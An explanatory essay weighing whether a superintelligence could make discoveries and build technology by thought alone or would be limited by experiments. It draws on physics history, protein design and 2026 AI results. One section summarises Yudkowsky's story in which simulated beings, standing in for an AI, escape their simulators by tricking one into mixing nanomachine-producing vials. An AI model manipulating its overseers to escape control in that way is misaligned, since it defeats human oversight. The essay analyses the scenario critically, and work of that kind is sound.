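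Three board games are weak evidence for any prediction about engineering, but chess supports the critics better than Go does. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In one such position, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and for most of that time grandmasters can't see any progress, even though the rules are those of ordinary chess. AlphaZero's play may look familiar partly because it is still far from perfect.

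*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains how we can know physical laws without foreseeing all the technology they allow. Similarly, the rules of chess determine every possible game, but no player can see all their consequences.

People can sometimes learn surprising ideas from an AI, though. Researchers at Google DeepMind later extracted some unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and showed examples to four chess grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that involved those ideas.

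Each side is probably right about some technologies. The essay's argument is strongest where machines are already close to an upper limit. For example, a superintelligence's gas-fired power station would still need a hot part, a cold part and a way to turn the flow of heat into motion. If it ran at the same temperature as today's stations, it could get at most about 1.3 times as much electricity from the same gas. Computing and molecular machinery have far more room for improvement, and people have explored only a tiny part of what is possible, so a superintelligence is less likely to use familiar designs there.

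A device can look strange and still be easy to check. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and no engineer would have drawn it. But engineers could calculate how it would send and receive radio waves, and they tested it in the usual way before the launch.

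## Could a superintelligence find such surprises by reasoning alone?

The program that designed NASA's bent antenna worked in simulation, because engineers know the rules for radio waves and applying them takes little computation. Bednorz and Müller had to bake oxides and cool them to find their superconductor. If a superintelligence could make most discoveries in simulation, it would need only computers. Otherwise it would also need laboratories, materials and time, and people would have more chances to notice what it was doing.

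### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* argues that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than people expect. On an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, sending a picture of about four million bits over seven weeks, at one bit per second. With ten years to study each picture before the next one comes, the humans work out that they are seeing objects move in a space with five dimensions. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as they predicted.

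The senders turn out to be rather stupid beings who are probably running the humans' universe as a simulation. In the story, the humans represent a superintelligence and the senders represent us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. (Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing.) He adds that it might even guess general relativity from one frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

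One of his reasons is that mathematicians don't need data to invent the right mathematics. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein used it. Another is that the theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data is very high. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but a webcam frame can contain millions of bits. Defenders of the claim add that the basic laws of physics might fit into a computer program of less than a kilobyte.

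titotal replied in 2023 that the right *kind* of data matters more than the amount. A few frames would teach an AI a lot, such as that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions and that they can speed up. But frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

Many theories could explain a video of a falling apple. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating rocket. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, seems less plausible at first because it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

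In a video, two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together, which would seem to count against Newton's law of gravity. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual attraction moves each of them only about a nanometre in ten seconds, or roughly a millionth of a webcam pixel. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Cavendish could measure the gravitational pull between objects only by using balls of up to 160 kilograms and shielding his apparatus from draughts.

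It is even harder to tell general relativity from Newton's theory this way. Over a one-metre drop, their predictions differ by less than the width of a proton. Bayes' rule gives the odds of general relativity against Newton after you watch the video:

new odds = old odds × P(video | general relativity) / P(video | Newton)

Here P(video | Newton) is the probability of seeing that video if Newton's theory were true. The two probabilities are practically equal, so the odds stay where they were. A longer video or a more intelligent viewer wouldn't change that.

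Defenders reply that a real photograph contains other clues. The colours depend on quantum physics, for example, and some laws of physics wouldn't allow apples or cameras. These clues exist, but an AI would first have to know that it was looking at a photograph. titotal's post shows images of an apple and some grass, and titotal explains near the end that both are computer graphics whose code contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from those images would have been wrong about where they came from.

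Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim mostly withstands titotal's reply, because Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration. titotal interprets him as saying that the AI would think it fairly likely, and the reply succeeds against that stronger claim. Einstein began with something close to one of titotal's rival explanations. In 1907 he realised that acceleration mimics gravity, so a person in a closed rocket couldn't easily tell the two apart. A very clever viewer might reason from the apple to general relativity in the same way, but couldn't confirm the theory from the webcam footage.

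### When is a hypothesis good enough to act on?

General relativity is the best real example of someone finding a law mostly by thinking. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses it to ask what today's AI systems lack. Newton's theory had only one known failure at the time, in Mercury's orbit, so a program that only sought a better fit to the data would have found almost nothing to improve. Einstein was bothered instead by a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acted directly across empty space while electromagnetism worked through fields.

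Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a large language model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to abandon nearly correct equations in 1913. But he argues that language models can't invent such assumptions, because they have no physical experience to draw on. If he is right, a superintelligence with a different design needn't share that limit, since a human brain came up with the assumptions.

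*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that careful thinkers didn't have to wait for the 1919 eclipse test of general relativity, because the theory already gave the right orbit for Mercury. But the measurements of that orbit came from generations of astronomers with telescopes.

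Einstein had also reasoned his way to a wrong answer earlier. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun would bend passing starlight by about half the amount his finished theory gives. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out before they could. A successful measurement would have shown that his prediction was wrong.

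Sometimes the data already exist and nobody has understood them. When Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces. She was right, but she did no experiment to support the idea, and physicists ignored it for four years. A superintelligence reading the same papers would surely have taken it seriously, and could have proposed the chemical test that settled the matter in 1938. Data people have already collected may contain similar discoveries.

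You can also act before you know which hypothesis is true, if you build something that works either way. In 1977 American engineers launched an early navigation satellite whose clock could run with or without a correction for relativity. They left the correction off for about three weeks, saw the clock drift by almost exactly the predicted amount, and turned it on. If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI could likewise build something that works under any of its ten best guesses. This works well for a few doubts about one part, but ten independent yes-or-no doubts give 1,024 combinations, and the method fails if the truth isn't among the guesses.

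An AI looking for unknown laws would have very many candidates to consider. String theory alone allows roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AI in physics. Directly observing quantum effects of gravity would take a machine about a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider.

On 25 November 2026, a theorist at Stanford and OpenAI posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had helped with the calculations and proofs over several months. Huxiu reports that other physicists found that the paper assumes some of the hardest steps or leaves them for later. Experts can eventually settle whether the theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still be false. Nobody could safely build a machine that relied on it without data from the conditions where its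 predictions differ from those of rival theories.

### Is it cheaper to calculate or to try?

An AI looking for unknown consequences of known laws is in a better position, because it already has the equations. In principle, it could work out how a new material behaves without making it, but the calculation may take far more work than the experiment. For example, anyone with a freezer and a thermometer can measure the melting point of ice, but supercomputer calculations of it still differ by tens of degrees.

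A third method is to learn from measurements that other people have already made. In 2008 sceptics told Yudkowsky's side of the debate that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, because the calculation was too hard. By 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of most proteins it was tested on with high accuracy. It learned patterns from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over about fifty years, rather than solving the quantum equations.

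AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt claims that a problem is out of reach because the obvious calculation is too long. But its shortcut depended on data from a huge number of experiments, and nobody has comparable data for diamond machinery or most other devices that don't exist yet. Predicting a protein's shape also isn't enough to predict everything the protein will do inside a cell.

People who design materials often combine all three methods. In *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, Dubach describes how Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32.6 million possible materials by computer in about 80 hours. This narrowed the candidates to 18, but the researchers still had to make something and test it. Within nine months, they had a working battery that used 70% less lithium.

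### How many tries would a nanomachine need?

*That Alien Message* ends with the humans escaping from the simulation. They trick one of their simulators into mixing vials that arrive in the post. The proteins in the vials assemble themselves into simple nanomachines, which build better ones, which in turn build even better ones. The escape takes three days by the simulators' clock, counting from their first conversation with the humans, and every step works the first time.

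Critics think a real AI would need many rounds of trial and error to build nanomachines, even if such machines are possible. An electronics engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a similar set of tested parts for nanomachines. Simulating them would take the large amounts of computation described earlier. Parts can also behave in ways their designers didn't intend, as one of the Ottawa team's tools did.

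If Anyone Builds It accepts that experiments can hold back even a very fast thinker, and uses a shopping trip as an illustration. If you spend two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour choosing food, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72. After that, only faster shopping would help much. For research, you can write the total time roughly as:

time = number of rounds × (thinking time + experiment time)

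A project that needs 500 rounds, each with a week of thinking and a week in the laboratory, takes about 19 years. Instant thinking reduces that only to about ten years. If the thinker also needs just 50 rounds, the project takes about a year, and if each experiment then takes a day instead of a week, it takes about seven weeks.

The book's supplement therefore focuses on ways to run fewer and shorter experiments. A better thinker might notice that old observations already contain the answer. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test, or test several things together and separate their effects afterwards. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could change an experiment without waiting for a technician.

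The paper gives the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing bottlenecks. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after their methods had improved. The project finished two years early but still took about thirteen years.

Protein design gives a better idea of how much can be done with existing data. In 2023, a team led by researchers at the University of Washington used the AI program RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. About 19% of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods.

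At that rate, if a machine has ten new parts and you make one design for each, the chance that all ten work on the first attempt is 0.19¹⁰, or about one in 16 million. If you make 20 versions of every part and test all 200 at once, the chance that every part has at least one working version is about 86%. Both figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently. You would still have to find out which versions worked and whether they worked together, so this would take a few rounds of testing.

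The critics are probably right about the first machine of a new kind, such as a diamond factory, because the relevant measurements don't exist. Their case is weaker for machines made from proteins, where an AI could start from decades of data and order the parts from existing companies. Even then, a plan that allowed for failures would be much more likely to succeed than the single mailing in the story.

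Neither side has reliable estimates of how long this would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody tries to estimate the time or resources a very capable AI would need to develop a particular technology.

### What has AI discovered so far?

AI's most surprising results have come from mathematics and computing, where the rules are fixed and a computer can check an answer. One concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method students learn takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, mathematicians reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true minimum to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). This means that a faster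 method exists than any experts had found, though not one as fast as many had expected.

The other example has more obvious practical consequences. HAWK was a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an AI model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

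The weakness in HAWK was an unknown consequence of published rules, and the AI needed no laboratory to find it. If a defence relies on nobody having noticed a flaw in a mathematical design, this is good evidence that reasoning alone can defeat it. (AI's most famous proof was less of a surprise. When an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, they confirmed what most mathematicians already believed.)

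OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory sounds more like a discovery about nature. In October 2026 it announced a proof that the version of the theory describing the carriers of the strong nuclear force without quarks is mathematically well defined. A committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross confirmed in November that the proof had passed Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Huxiu reports that the committee needed AI to understand the Lean code. Some critics argue that the rules of the million-dollar prize for this problem require a stronger result.

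The proof adds no new law of physics. Yang and Mills wrote down this kind of theory in 1954, and physicists have long used it to predict the results of collisions. 4gravitons explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) that these physicists relied on well-tested approximations and computer simulations, without a proof that the exact theory made sense. They now know that it does, but its predictions haven't changed.

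AI has also become extremely good at the calculations theoretical physicists do. The Indian physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so no AI could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju showed it the official solutions to the rest, it correctly identified errors in some of them. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than three dollars per correct answer.

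Other tests made AI look worse at physics than it was. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers that standard tests had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. Most of the other answers had been marked wrong because of faulty questions or marking.

AI has also solved some open problems in physics. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that, in a certain kind of imaginary universe, hot gas turns into a black hole above a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in a theory without gravity, but for more than twenty years nobody finished the calculation needed to tell whether the change in that theory is sudden or gradual. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that a group of Claude copies had finished the calculation, checking one another's work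 at each step, and that the change is sudden. Claude also found the exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

AI programs can design unfamiliar experiments too. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Physics* (2025) mentions working designs that people wouldn't have thought of. One added a three-kilometre ring of light to a gravitational-wave detector, and physicists needed months to understand it. The design turned out to use an idea that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier.

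No AI had found a new fundamental law by early December 2026. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It gives AI examples of solutions and equations, including a formula for how tightly dark matter clusters. It has only a question mark in place of an AI example for frameworks, where the human examples include calculus.

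The best test of whether AI could find new laws uses imaginary worlds. The British research funder ARIA built five of them, each with about five rules that don't hold on Earth, and gave AI agents simulated instruments to experiment with. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in a world about cause and effect. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics world.

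ARIA published these results in June, and the best models have improved since. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted each model's best of three attempts in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules. Even so, the agents proposed and tested ideas, and found rules they couldn't have read about. They might do the same in our universe, but its undiscovered laws probably show up only in conditions that are very hard to create.

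Making a new material is harder than predicting one. Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, counts the company's program GNoME among AI's scientific breakthroughs. In 2023 it predicted about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. But a prediction that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it or whether it is useful.

A robotic laboratory in Berkeley tried to close that gap the same year. It reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, with AI choosing the recipes and analysing the products. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. They found that about two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the computer had predicted. The robots had mixed and heated the powders without much trouble, but the software had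 misidentified the products.
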